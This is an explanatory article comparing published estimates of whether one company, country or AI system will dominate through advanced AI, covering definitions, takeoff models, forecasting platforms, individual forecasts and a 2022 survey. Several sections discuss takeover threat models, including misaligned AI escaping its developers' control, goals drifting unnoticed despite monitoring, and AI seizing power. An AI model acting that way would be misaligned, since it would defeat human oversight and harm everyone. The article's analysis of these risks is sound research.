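# How likely is one company or country to dominate through AI? The published estimates compared

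## What the numbers are meant to measure

Forecasts of AI dominance estimate how likely it is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will leave one company, country or AI system far more powerful than everyone else. Most concern either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The idea of such dominance began among philosophers and has since spread to the study of international relations. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a state that gained a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace today's anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure foreign governments about its AI,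 says it is "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible.

The published probabilities run from a few percent to well over half. Some of that spread is disagreement about the future, and some comes from people answering different questions, since they mean quite different things by "dominant". Below, "dominance probability" means any stated chance that one actor ends up dominant, however the source defines the word.

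### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

Two of the main terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrowed the set theory word for a set with one member to describe a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

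The definition is otherwise very broad. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nothing else can thwart, or even a self-enforcing moral code that everyone came to follow. It can contain any number of people and groups with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom's examples share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

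Other writers use the word more narrowly. The textbook answer *What is an AI singleton?* defines an "AI singleton" as an AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans. The essay *Paths to singleton* uses "singleton" only for a single superintelligent agent that controls everything. A world republic meets neither definition. So two people with identical expectations about the future could give different probabilities of "a singleton", and the one using Bostrom's definition should give the higher number.

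Bostrom's second term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A project could have this advantage and not use it. Bostrom's historical comparison is the United States between 1945 and 1949, which alone had nuclear weapons and may have been within reach of a decisive military advantage, but did not set up a world government by force. Bostrom therefore asks separately whether a project would gain the advantage and whether it would then form a singleton, and thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to form one. A singleton could also come about by treaty, without anyone holding a decisive advantage, so the probability of a singleton could be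 higher or lower than the probability of a decisive advantage.

Policy writers have since adapted the term to states, mostly by making it stricter or more military:

- *Demonstrating Restraint* adds permanence. The holder must be able to get its way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely.
- *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, separates "subnuclear dominance", where a state can subdue rivals but nuclear deterrence still holds, from a "strategic monopoly", where deterrence fails and one state has complete control.
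- *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses "decisive military advantage" for superiority over states that lack superintelligence, and sets the bar at undermining a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

A country could have the best AI, the fastest-growing economy and the strongest conventional forces in the world and still not meet the nuclear condition.

### Unipolar and multipolar outcomes

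A unipolar outcome is a world in which one actor holds dominant power after advanced AI arrives, and a multipolar outcome is one in which several do. The classification depends on what counts as an actor. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences. They call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future, and multipolar if several do so by cooperating or fighting. A strategist would more likely count states. If one country ruled the world with the help of several superintelligences of comparable strength, the strategist would call the result unipolar, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein might well call it multipolar.

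### Where the definitions come apart

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) distinguishes the chance of a singleton from the chance that a small group captures the future. Open publication of AI research seems to lower both, but Bostrom treats these as separate effects because many people's wishes can shape the future under a singleton too. For example, if the world's states agreed by treaty to found a democratic world government with the means to enforce its laws, the result would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though no single company or country dominated.

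Suppose a company builds AGI in March and two rivals follow in May. A forecast that the company would be first would prove correct, but its two-month lead may soon be gone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over competitors who have only today's systems but none over those slightly behind. *The Manhattan Trap* allows for the possibility that the technology spreads gradually through many economies, as the machinery of the Industrial Revolution did, in which case the state that leads in development may gain little. Grace adds that a company might sell copies of its AI to organisations everywhere, each of which would use them for its own ends. The AI would then do most of the world's work without making anybody dominant.

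In the third case, no human group wins. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes, among its objections to a national race for superintelligence, that the systems may be misaligned, meaning they have goals their makers did not intend, and may seize power for themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein likewise allow that an AI may begin to pursue its goals autonomously because its designers released it, by accident, or through its own efforts. If an escaped system then took control of the world, the outcome would be unipolar and a singleton, but no company or country would be in charge. Anyone estimating the chance of "one project taking over" has to decide whether to count this case, and people do not always say what they decided.

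### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes hours, days or weeks, and slow if it takes many years or decades. The speed is thought to matter because it determines how much a lead helps. If a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and the takeoff lasts ten years at a steady pace, the rival trails by a twentieth of the distance. If the takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes three months before the rival starts. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case for an American race to superintelligence in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which he wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if progress became that rapid. The lead can also grow during the takeoff. As Grace summarises Bostrom,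 if progress accelerates, a project that starts just behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

How fast the takeoff will be is in dispute. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate one likely, and the reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* calls the argument for this one of the most controversial in the book. There is also some dispute over how much the speed matters. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that a gradual takeoff does not rule such an advantage out. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model the length of the takeoff drops out altogether. Two AIs each need a takeoff time T, and the second starts later by a lag L. After its takeoff the first needs a time A to prepare an attack, and the second needs a time D to prepare a defence. The first wins if its attack comes before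 the defence is ready:

T + A < L + T + D, which reduces to A < L + D.

T appears on both sides because the two AIs' takeoffs are equally long in the model. Speed can still matter indirectly, for instance if an AI is so capable after its takeoff that it needs less time to plan an attack or a defence.

### Five questions for every estimate

With the terms in place, a reader can put the same five questions to any published number.

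1. What event does it describe? Being first to AGI, holding a decisive strategic advantage and forming a singleton are different events, and a forecaster can reasonably think the first almost certain to happen to somebody and the last very unlikely.
2. Given what condition? Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, for example, define their problem as the probability of a unipolar outcome given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI exists. Their question leaves open how likely such an AGI is.
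3. By when? Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will *eventually* form a singleton. A forecast of the same event by 2035 cannot sensibly be higher, and may be far lower.
4. Given by whom? One essayist, a few hundred survey respondents and a crowd of anonymous traders can all produce "30%".
5. Elicited how? The number may be a remark in an essay, a survey answer, a scored forecast or a price. In a strategy game it may be no more than the share of sessions that ended a certain way.

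### Conditional probability

The second question causes the most trouble because authors often don't state the condition. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing if another is true. For example, a forecaster might picture 100 equally likely futures. Someone builds AGI by 2040 in 50 of them, and a single company ends up dominant in 10 of those 50. No single company becomes dominant in the futures without AGI.

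The forecaster's chance of a dominant company is then 10 in 100, or 10%. Given AGI by 2040, it is 10 in 50, or 20%. Suppose further that the takeoff is fast in 20 of the 50 AGI futures, and that these 20 include 8 of the 10 futures with a dominant company. Given AGI and a fast takeoff, the chance of dominance is 8 in 20, or 40%. The same forecaster can therefore answer 10%, 20% or 40%, depending on what the question assumes, and three newspaper articles quoting one figure each would seem to disagree.

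It also matters which event is taken as given. Of the 10 futures with a dominant company, 8 had a fast takeoff, so the chance of a fast takeoff *given dominance* is 80%. The chance of dominance *given a fast takeoff* is half that, 40%, and the two are easy to confuse when the wording is loose.

### How surveys, forecasting platforms and markets produce a number

In a survey, researchers choose whom to ask and how to word the question. Each respondent gives a number, and the researchers usually report the median (the middle answer) or the mean. Generally nobody scores the answers years later, so respondents face no penalty for a careless one.

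Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, scores its forecasters. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the answer is yes or no. Anyone can sign up and enter a probability, and *Less Noise, More Truth*, published by Metaculus, says the scoring is designed to reward forecasters for stating what they believe. The community prediction is the median of the forecasts, with recent ones weighted more heavily. When there are few forecasters, it can change even though nobody has changed their mind. In an example from the platform's guide, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. On the second day Cedar joins with 20%, and it falls to 60%. On the fourth day, after Bailey has withdrawn, it is 50%.

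When a Metaculus question lists several candidates, such as companies that might be first, the community predictions for the candidates need not add up to 100%. Metaculus also asks conditional questions in pairs, one in case the condition comes true and one in case it does not. It annuls the question that turns out not to apply, and forecasters get no score for it.

A market price comes from people betting money. On the betting platform Polymarket, a "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and a "No" share pays $1 if it does not. If one trader offers $0.60 for Yes and another offers $0.40 for No, the platform matches them because their offers add up to $1, and this sets the market's first price. After that, the site displays the midpoint between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller will accept. If those are $0.34 and $0.40, the site shows 37%. If the two prices are more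 than ten cents apart, it shows the price of the last trade instead.

Polymarket presents this price as a probability, and economists have asked how far that is justified. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reviews the theory. In a simple model by the economist Charles Manski, where traders bet everything they have, the traders' average belief can be anywhere from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*² when the price is *p*. At a price of 37 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 14% to 60%. Later models narrowed the range, and the price equals the average belief under particular assumptions about traders' attitudes to risk and the spread of their beliefs.

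Bürgi and colleagues also checked more than 300,000 prices from Kalshi, a licensed American prediction market, against outcomes. Events with higher prices did happen more often, but buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. If that loss held at a price of 5 cents, the event would happen about 2% of the time rather than the 5% implied by the price, ignoring fees. A low price on an outsider in an AI race therefore probably overstates its chance of winning.

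Those Kalshi prices all date from the last ten days or so before a market closed. For contracts further from closing, Bürgi and colleagues cite earlier research on another exchange, InTrade, which found outsiders priced too high and favourites too low. One explanation given in that research is that traders discount a payout they must wait for. A trader who is 90% sure of something that will be settled in five years has little reason to pay 90 cents for it today, unless the platform pays interest on the stake.

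## Probabilities stated by individual researchers and writers

Few people who write about AI dominance have published a probability for it. The published estimates range from less than 1% to 75%, and the lowest and highest are for different events.

The highest estimate is from the researcher Jacy Anthis, who keeps a public list of beliefs and their probabilities, *My Answers to the Big Questions*. The 2021 version gives a 75% probability that a single superintelligence will exist for long enough to become more powerful than any one government. Brian Tomasik gives the next highest estimate in *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, a 72% probability that Earth will eventually be controlled by a singleton "of some sort". Tomasik's friend Pablo Stafforini gave 70% on the same question in *My beliefs* in 2015, and lowered this to 60% in *My beliefs, updated* in November 2020.

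At the other end, the economist Robin Hanson's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) gives "much less than one percent" to a scenario in which one AI escapes its owners' control and takes over. Two essays give estimates in between. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay on soft takeoff gives 30% or more, and *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay about rivalry between nuclear states, gives about 17%.

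| Source | Date of the number | Event | Taken as given | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis | November 2024 | One superintelligence exists alone until it is more powerful than any single government | Nothing stated | 75% |
| Tomasik | 2015 or earlier, since kept | A singleton of any sort eventually controls Earth | Nothing stated | 72% |
| Stafforini | 2015; November 2020 | The same | Nothing stated | 70%; 60% |
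| Kokotajlo | September 2019 | One project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to | The future is like the Industrial Revolution, 10 to 100 times faster | 30% or more |
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | After April 2025 | One nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it, without an existential catastrophe | Superintelligence gets built | About 17% |
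| Hanson | 2023 | One AI grows inside one project, its goals change unnoticed, and it takes over | Nothing stated | "Much less than one percent" |

### An eventual singleton of any kind

Tomasik's question is the broadest in the table. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and "of some sort" covers a world government founded by treaty. He separately gives a 25% probability to a full world government forming before human-level AGI. If such a government counts as a singleton, up to 25 of his 72 percentage points could come from futures in which the world united politically before AGI existed.

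To answer independently, Stafforini copied Tomasik's table, deleted the column of answers, reordered the rows and filled in his own numbers before looking at Tomasik's. Their estimates for a singleton were two percentage points apart, although they disagreed greatly on other questions, such as whether free will is compatible with determinism (98% against 5%). They also differed on how a singleton might arise. Stafforini gave a world government before AGI a 15% probability, while Tomasik at the time gave it 35%.

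Both lists also include the chance that a government builds the first human-level AGI and the chance that, if so, it is the US government. Tomasik's estimates are 62% and 50%, which multiply to a 31% chance that the US government is first, if humans build AGI at all. Stafforini's 2020 estimates, 35% and 45%, multiply to about 16%. Neither list includes an estimate of how far ahead the first government would be.

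Bostrom thinks his own singleton hypothesis, which is nearly the same proposition, is "more likely true than not". That means above 50%, but he gives no exact figure. A New Yorker profile, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), says he "rarely makes concrete predictions". His main reason is that people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and a singleton would continue the trend. He expects better surveillance, lie detection and AI to make a singleton easier to form, and widespread cryptography to make some kinds harder. He also thinks a catastrophe could build support for one, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. Much of this would apply in a world without AGI, so his estimate should not be quoted as better than even odds of dominance *through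 AI*.

### A single superintelligence

Anthis's event does require AI, but the AI could fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage. For example, Anthis's wording would cover an AI that could outmatch the American government but not the American, Chinese and European governments acting together. The wording also doesn't specify whether a company, a state or the superintelligence itself would be in charge.

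Anthis raised the estimate from 65% to 70% in February 2023 and to 75% in November 2024, both times citing "generally shortening AI timelines". On the same dates, Anthis moved the median forecast for AGI from 2055 to 2048 and then to 2036. In March 2026 Anthis moved that forecast to 2032 but recorded no change to the 75%. Anthis doesn't explain in the log why an earlier AGI should make a single superintelligence more likely. Perhaps rivals and regulators would have less time to react. Traders in a small play-money market on Anthis's exact sentence, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, at one point put the probability at 64%.

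Two of the writers with high estimates also think a slow takeoff is likely. Anthis gives 70% to a takeoff slower than the midpoint of the "soft" and "hard" positions of 2021, and 75% to a single dominant superintelligence. These imply at least a 45% chance of both (70 + 75 − 100 = 45). Tomasik gives 70% to a soft takeoff and 72% to a singleton, which implies at least a 42% chance of both, though his singleton could be a treaty organisation. Anthis therefore needs to explain how one AI could get ahead when progress is gradual. Neither list includes arguments for its numbers, but Kokotajlo tries to explain in his essay how one AI could get ahead this way.

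### Kokotajlo's argument that a slow takeoff is enough

Kokotajlo tried to show that one project might come out far ahead even if Paul Christiano's forecast was right. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected the future to be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". People often cited him in support of the view that rivals will be only slightly behind the leader, because sudden jumps in technology are rare and no single project is likely to out-invent the rest of the world combined. On this view, rivals can also form a coalition against the leader if it becomes threatening.

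He began with military history, comparing states using the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have been 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. His example is the Germany of 1939 fighting everyone in 1910. He also noted that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. So a lead of about 30 years would have been enough to conquer the world, but no state ever had a lead that long.

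Thirty years of progress would take 3 years if history ran 10 times faster, and about four months if it ran 100 times faster. Leads of that length are much easier to imagine than a 30-year lead.

To explain how a project could build up a lead, Kokotajlo used a simple model in which each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. Every project can use the published discoveries as well as its own hoard. Suppose the world publishes 100 discoveries a month, the leading project hoards 10 and the runner-up hoards 9. After a year the leader can use 1,320 discoveries and the runner-up 1,308. The lead has grown to 12 discoveries, even though the rest of the world invents about ten times as much as the leader, but it is still under 1% of the total. The model explains why a lead might grow, but for the lead to become large, discoveries must also speed up later discoveries, which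 Kokotajlo assumed too.

The leading project also has to keep its lead despite leaks and have enough money to continue. He argued that spying would not become 10 to 100 times more effective just because research had sped up, since people and institutions would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. DeepMind had never made a profit by 2019, but its parent company kept funding it.

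The figures in Kokotajlo's closing scenario do not match the stated speed-up of 10 to 100 times. The leader's lead shrinks to six months, which Kokotajlo equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at that speed-up six months is worth 5 to 50 years. Reaching the 30-year threshold in six months requires progress to be at least 60 times faster, so the lead would fall short over most of the stated range unless it were longer or progress had accelerated further by then.

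In reply to the point about coalitions, Kokotajlo argued that sharing AI research would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because he thought research depended on a few talented people talking face to face. He also argued that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. This second reply preserves his conclusion by broadening the meaning of "project", and he admitted some unease about how far to broaden it, since the entire world economy might then count as a dominant project today.

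Critics in the online discussion of the essay focused on the income a company gives up by hoarding its discoveries instead of selling them. If AI is making the whole economy grow very quickly, they argued, rivals who sell and reinvest will soon have far more to spend, and within a few years even a rich backer will be poor by comparison. Kokotajlo granted that this could shrink the hoarder's lead, and suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the growing economy to fund its own secret project. One critic agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Another pointed out that a country with one company 30 years ahead of its time is much weaker than a country that is 30 years ahead as a whole.

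Kokotajlo promised an improved version but never published it, because while writing it he decided that "the original argument made a big mistake". The 30% therefore reflects his view in September 2019. It covered only the *ability* to take over, which he did not expect a human group to use. He thought that if the leading project's AI was under control, its makers might prefer to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

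### Why Hanson's number is so low

The scenario Hanson describes depends on several assumptions. One project makes an unusually large advance, the advance improves abilities across the board, and the project keeps it secret for a long time. The AI then becomes an agent with its own goals, those goals change radically as it grows, and its owners fail to notice despite testing and monitoring it closely. Hanson thinks each of the first three assumptions is quite rare in the history of technology and all three together are rarer still, and he also doubts the rest.

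Probabilities fall quickly in a chain like this. If each of the six steps had, for illustration, a 40% chance given the ones before it, all six would happen about 0.4% of the time (0.4⁶ ≈ 0.004) and the first three 6.4% of the time. Those three describe a project with a large, general and secret lead, which is close to what most people mean by a company that could dominate, and they don't require it to lose control of its AI. Hanson would presumably put each of the three well below 40%. But his published number is for all six steps, so somebody who agreed with him about every step could give a noticeably higher probability to a company or state winning with its AI under control.

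Hanson's standard of power is also much higher than Anthis's. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, defines "foom" as a small system rapidly gaining far more power than everyone else on Earth combined. In online discussions, people have recalled Hanson's probability as about 1% and as about 5%. One of them added that the 1% was for AI built by a very small group, excluding AI built by large companies and governments. A national programme with a superpower's resources might never count as a small system.

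### The "Geopolitical Singularity" table

The 17% in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* comes with its arithmetic. The author expects advanced AI to upset the balance of power so badly that one nation may become able to disable the armed forces of others, nuclear weapons included, with very little retaliation. Such a situation can't last, in the author's view, and will settle in one of three ways:

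- In a unipolar outcome, one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the course of the future.
- In a multipolar outcome, no nation has such an advantage, and this remains so until at least the end of the century.
- In an existential catastrophe, humanity is destroyed or loses power over its future.

The author estimates about a 50% chance that the world reaches one of these by the end of 2031, and thinks someone will very likely build superintelligence eventually. The calculation starts from what the leading project tries to do. The last column below follows from the others and is not in the original.

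| The leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Attempt, no catastrophe | Attempt, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 (17%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| A multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 (25%) | 1/12 (8%) |

The probabilities of the catastrophic outcomes add up to 7/12, or about 58%, and most of that comes from attempts at dominance. The author rates those attempts as very dangerous because a project in a race has little time for safety work, and because other nuclear powers that discover a secret bid for superintelligence may respond with threats, sabotage or a pre-emptive attack. Discovery might not stop the bid, though. After a defector revealed the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme, two years passed before foreign governments carried out inspections, and an AI project might need only a few months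 to succeed.

The 17% is the chance that a *nation* dominates and humanity avoids existential catastrophe, which matters a great deal when comparing it with other estimates. The author classifies a single international project, in which the nuclear powers jointly build one superintelligence that serves all their governments, as "multipolar", though Bostrom would probably call it a singleton. The author also classifies an AI takeover as "existential catastrophe", even if one AI ends up controlling everything.

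The method also counts every attempt at dominance that avoids catastrophe as a success. But in one of the author's stories, other states catch a nuclear power making a secret bid for dominance and force it to join a multinational project. The table has no cell for an attempt at a unipolar outcome that ends in a multipolar one. If a quarter of the attempts that avoid catastrophe ended that way, the unipolar figure would drop from 17% to 12.5% and the multipolar one would rise from 25% to about 29%. In another story, a state gains a decisive advantage and then gives it up so that all people have a roughly equal say. The author calls this multipolar too, although the definition above requires that no nation ever have such an advantage.

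The result is also very sensitive to the survival estimates. If attempts at dominance avoided catastrophe half the time instead of a quarter, the probability of the unipolar outcome would double to 33% and overtake that of the multipolar one. Someone who agreed with the author about what governments will attempt, but was more hopeful about keeping AI under control, could reach that figure.

One reader objected that the essay assumes AGI will give somebody a decisive advantage before it becomes a danger to everyone. The author replied that this was a misreading, but conceded that the essay's opening gave the wrong impression. The author thought the most likely outcome, at about 58%, was that AI takes over while nations compete or fail to cooperate. A human faction would gain a decisive advantage only if it had both a large secret lead and a way to control superintelligence, which the author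 called "an unlikely intersection".

### How a definition reversed one answer

In another online discussion, one participant called a unipolar takeoff likely, with a probability between 50% and 90%. This person used "unipolar" to mean that one AI, or a group of its copies, would be far ahead of the rest, or at least that the AIs that mattered would have values similar enough to rule out any serious breakdown in cooperation. The other participant used "multipolar" for any world containing agents with nontrivially different values, and thought that small differences in training could produce such agents, since people are almost clones of one another and still disagree about a great deal.

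The first participant agreed that a multipolar takeoff was more likely than not under this definition, although nobody had changed their prediction.

The two did not settle on a definition, and one definition probably wouldn't suit every purpose. The second participant pointed out that people normally treat the United States as one actor although it consists of 330 million individuals. A crowd of AIs with somewhat different values might likewise form one government. If the worry is war between AIs, it makes sense to count them as one when they won't fight. But the differences in their values still matter to the question of which values shape the future, even if the AIs cooperate perfectly.

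### Probabilities of AI takeover

The best-known personal estimates in this field are probabilities of disaster, which are easy to mistake for probabilities that one company or country will dominate. They include the 70% often quoted for Kokotajlo and, according to Longterm Wiki's summary, Christiano's 22% for an AI takeover.

An AI takeover means that AI systems end up in control instead of people. A government could dominate the world without an AI takeover by using AI that obeyed it perfectly. Many different AI systems could also take over together, leaving no single actor dominant, so a high probability of takeover sets no minimum on the probability that one AI, company or country dominates. It does limit the probability of a human winner. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will take power from all humans can give at most a 30% chance to a company or country holding on to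 dominant power.

Kokotajlo's more recent description of concentrated power doesn't fit neatly under either heading. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined one to five companies, each running perhaps a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. About "10 minds" would then decide almost everything. With one company this would be a unipolar world on most definitions. With five it might not be, though power would be more concentrated than it has ever been. He gave no odds for the different numbers of companies in that passage, and added that nobody yet knows how to choose the values those minds would have. (Kokotajlo is also a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario.)

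The blogger Scott Alexander lists many probabilities in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), but none for dominance by one actor. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, which makes the overall chance of that outcome 24% (0.8 × 0.3). This figure covers a regime with abhorrent values, along with partly misaligned AI, engineered plagues and nuclear war.

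Alexander's probability of an AI dictatorship could be higher than 24%, because that figure may leave out dictatorships that turn out fine. He thinks most successful coups would probably turn out that way, since a dictator with a secure position and unlimited wealth has little reason to be cruel. He does think coups within companies are unlikely, because a chief executive would need help from safety and security staff who might refuse. He finds a government coup "scarier" but expects Americans would have many chances to discover and prevent it.

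Some people also estimate takeoff speed rather than the probability of dominance. In an online reply to a critic of his model, Christiano put about 30% on the economy doubling within a single year without first having doubled over four years. He put perhaps 10–20% on the more extreme kind of world imagined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the originators of the idea that a single AI could rapidly improve itself and overtake everyone. Turning these numbers into a probability of dominance would also require an estimate of how much speed helps the leader. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, calls "fast" and "slow" takeoff bad concepts because they are unclear and people give them several different technical definitions.

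### Strong claims without numbers

Yudkowsky has no widely quoted estimate of the probability that one actor will dominate. Nor do Carl Shulman, who has written extensively on the consequences of advanced AI, or Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. MacAskill's work at Forethought treats a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as one of several grand challenges the world should prepare for. This doesn't imply a particular probability, since preparation could be worthwhile whether the risk is 5% or 50%.

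Other writers make claims that sound close to certain. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (December 2025) argues that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage "can only grow" until it yields a decisive strategic advantage. The argument assumes that the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, and that countries do not agree to stop dangerous development. The conclusion is weaker if either assumption is doubtful, but because the paper gives no probability, readers cannot tell how much weaker.

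Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, describes the same path more cautiously, as a strategy in which a developer races to build the first self-improving AGI and hopes it improves fast enough to cripple rivals who may be only slightly behind. Kokotajlo and his critics disagreed in 2019 about whether an AGI would improve that quickly. *Paths to singleton* sets out arguments for and against such an outcome and explicitly draws no conclusion about its likelihood.

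### How much weight one person's number can bear

Tomasik and Anthis are both modest about their bare lists of probabilities. Tomasik says most of his numbers are "quick intuitive guesses about somewhat vague propositions", which he gives only because they are a little more specific than words like "probable". Anthis recommends taking his list "with a chunk of salt". He also words every belief so that its probability is at least 50%, so readers see only the side of each question that Anthis favours.

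Nobody will ever score most of these estimates. Tomasik's estimate is for a singleton that forms "eventually", so the absence of one in 2050 would not show that he was wrong. People would notice if Hanson's scenario happened, but if it never does, that will be nearly as compatible with a probability of 10% as with one of 0.1%. None of these forecasters can have a track record on this question, though they may have good records on others.

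Errors can also go uncorrected when nobody checks these estimates. Anthis's main table gives a 77% probability to a gap of *less* than a year between the first AGI and the first superintelligence. His log of changes records 77%, lowered to 67% in March 2026, for a gap of *at least* a year. He can't have meant both, and the length of the gap affects how likely a single superintelligence is to get ahead of its rivals. Estimates also change as their authors reconsider them. In 2020 Stafforini rated the resilience of his singleton estimate, meaning how well it would stand up to further thought, as "medium". Over the next five years the estimate fell by ten percentage points, and his probability that a government would build the first AGI fell from 60% to 35%.

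The three highest numbers are also not independent. Stafforini hid Tomasik's answers, but the two were friends and Tomasik had chosen the questions. Anthis names both lists as inspiration. Rice's *Summary of my beliefs* later copied the table again and added a column for the "probability after social update", meaning after allowing for what other people think. Such updating is sensible, but it means that later entries partly repeat earlier ones. The three estimates of 60% to 75% are therefore much weaker evidence than the same estimates from three strangers would be.

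Estimates that come with an argument are more useful, even where the argument fails. Tomasik's 72% comes without one, so readers can only agree or disagree with it. Readers could object to Kokotajlo that a company that hoards its discoveries will run short of money, and he eventually withdrew his argument. They can also replace the 1/4 in the "Geopolitical Singularity" table with their own number and see how the 17% changes.

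## What surveys of researchers and experts have asked

Researchers have hardly ever asked survey respondents how likely it is that one company, country or AI system will end up dominant. Such a survey ought to be more informative than a few lists of beliefs by people who had read each other's, because it would put the same question to many people, most of whom had never seen one another's answers. The closest published result is probably a rating of 38%, from 2022, for the possibility that advanced AI stays confined to one laboratory or government programme. Most other surveys cover something related, such as a catastrophe or a loss of human control, and some measure only how worried people are.

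### One laboratory, several companies or everybody

The 38% comes from *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022). The three researchers, from the US National Intelligence University, wanted material for building scenarios. They listed 47 conditions the future might bring, such as an AI arms race or a fast takeoff, and asked people to rate each one's likelihood and its impact on society and security. They received 79 sets of likelihood ratings and 42 sets of impact ratings, and did not report a response rate. The first version of the paper came out a few weeks before ChatGPT, and the journal *Futures* published it in August 2023.

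Three of the conditions describe how widely advanced AI spreads.

| Condition | Definition in the paper | Average likelihood | Average impact (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolar | Only leading companies make the discoveries, in several countries and at about the same level | 66% | 56 |
| Decentralised | Anyone can get the AI through open-source networks, and it needs few resources | 49% | 40 |
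| Centralised | One laboratory or government programme discovers the AI and keeps it | 38% | 75 |

The online form worded the last condition differently, describing "concentrated" AI as developed by one organisation "with a significant lead". A company that was a year ahead and sold its AI worldwide would fit this description but not the paper's. The paper's would cover a laboratory that discovered advanced AI by chance and kept it secret, even if its rivals were only a month behind. Neither wording mentions power over others, so a respondent could rate the condition as likely and still expect governments to control the organisation.

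The categories also don't cover every outcome. If two American companies were equally advanced and far ahead of the rest of the world, the outcome would not be centralised, but it would not be multipolar either, because the paper's definition of multipolar requires several countries.

The ratings are also conditional, because respondents were told to assume that AI can reach radically transformative abilities this century, including the ability to improve itself repeatedly, and that no other catastrophe gets in the way. The suggested frame of reference was 2030 to 2070, but respondents were asked not to treat 2070 as a cutoff.

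Kilian and colleagues conclude that fewer people now expect a single institution to discover and control advanced AI. But they don't report an earlier result for the same question, so the survey alone can't show a decline.

### Why the 38% is not a probability

The three ratings add up to 153%. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge each condition independently and acknowledged that some of them overlap, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But ratings also added up to more than 100% for conditions that can't overlap. When respondents rated which part of the world would develop the first advanced AI, the averages were 78% for the United States and Western Europe, 54% for Asia-Pacific and 27% for Africa or Latin America, which add up to 159%. For the kind of developer that would be first, the averages were 70% for a company or research institution, 60% for a country, 38% for a coalition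 of states and 31% for an individual, which add up to 199%.

The respondents were probably rating how plausible each condition sounded. The wording on the form, that the project was "not about prediction or forecast", encouraged this. Dividing each rating by the total gives 43% for multipolar, 32% for decentralised and 25% for centralised, but these shares could be read as probabilities only if people had inflated all three ratings by the same proportion, and nothing in the data shows that they did.

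Respondents chose one of five verbal labels instead of writing down percentages. The form gave two different translations of the labels into numbers, one in its introduction and one just above the questions.

| Label | Range in the introduction | Range above the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 11–40% |
| Even chance | 40–60% | 41–60% |
| Likely | 60–80% | 61–90% |
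| Very likely | 80–95% | 91–100% |

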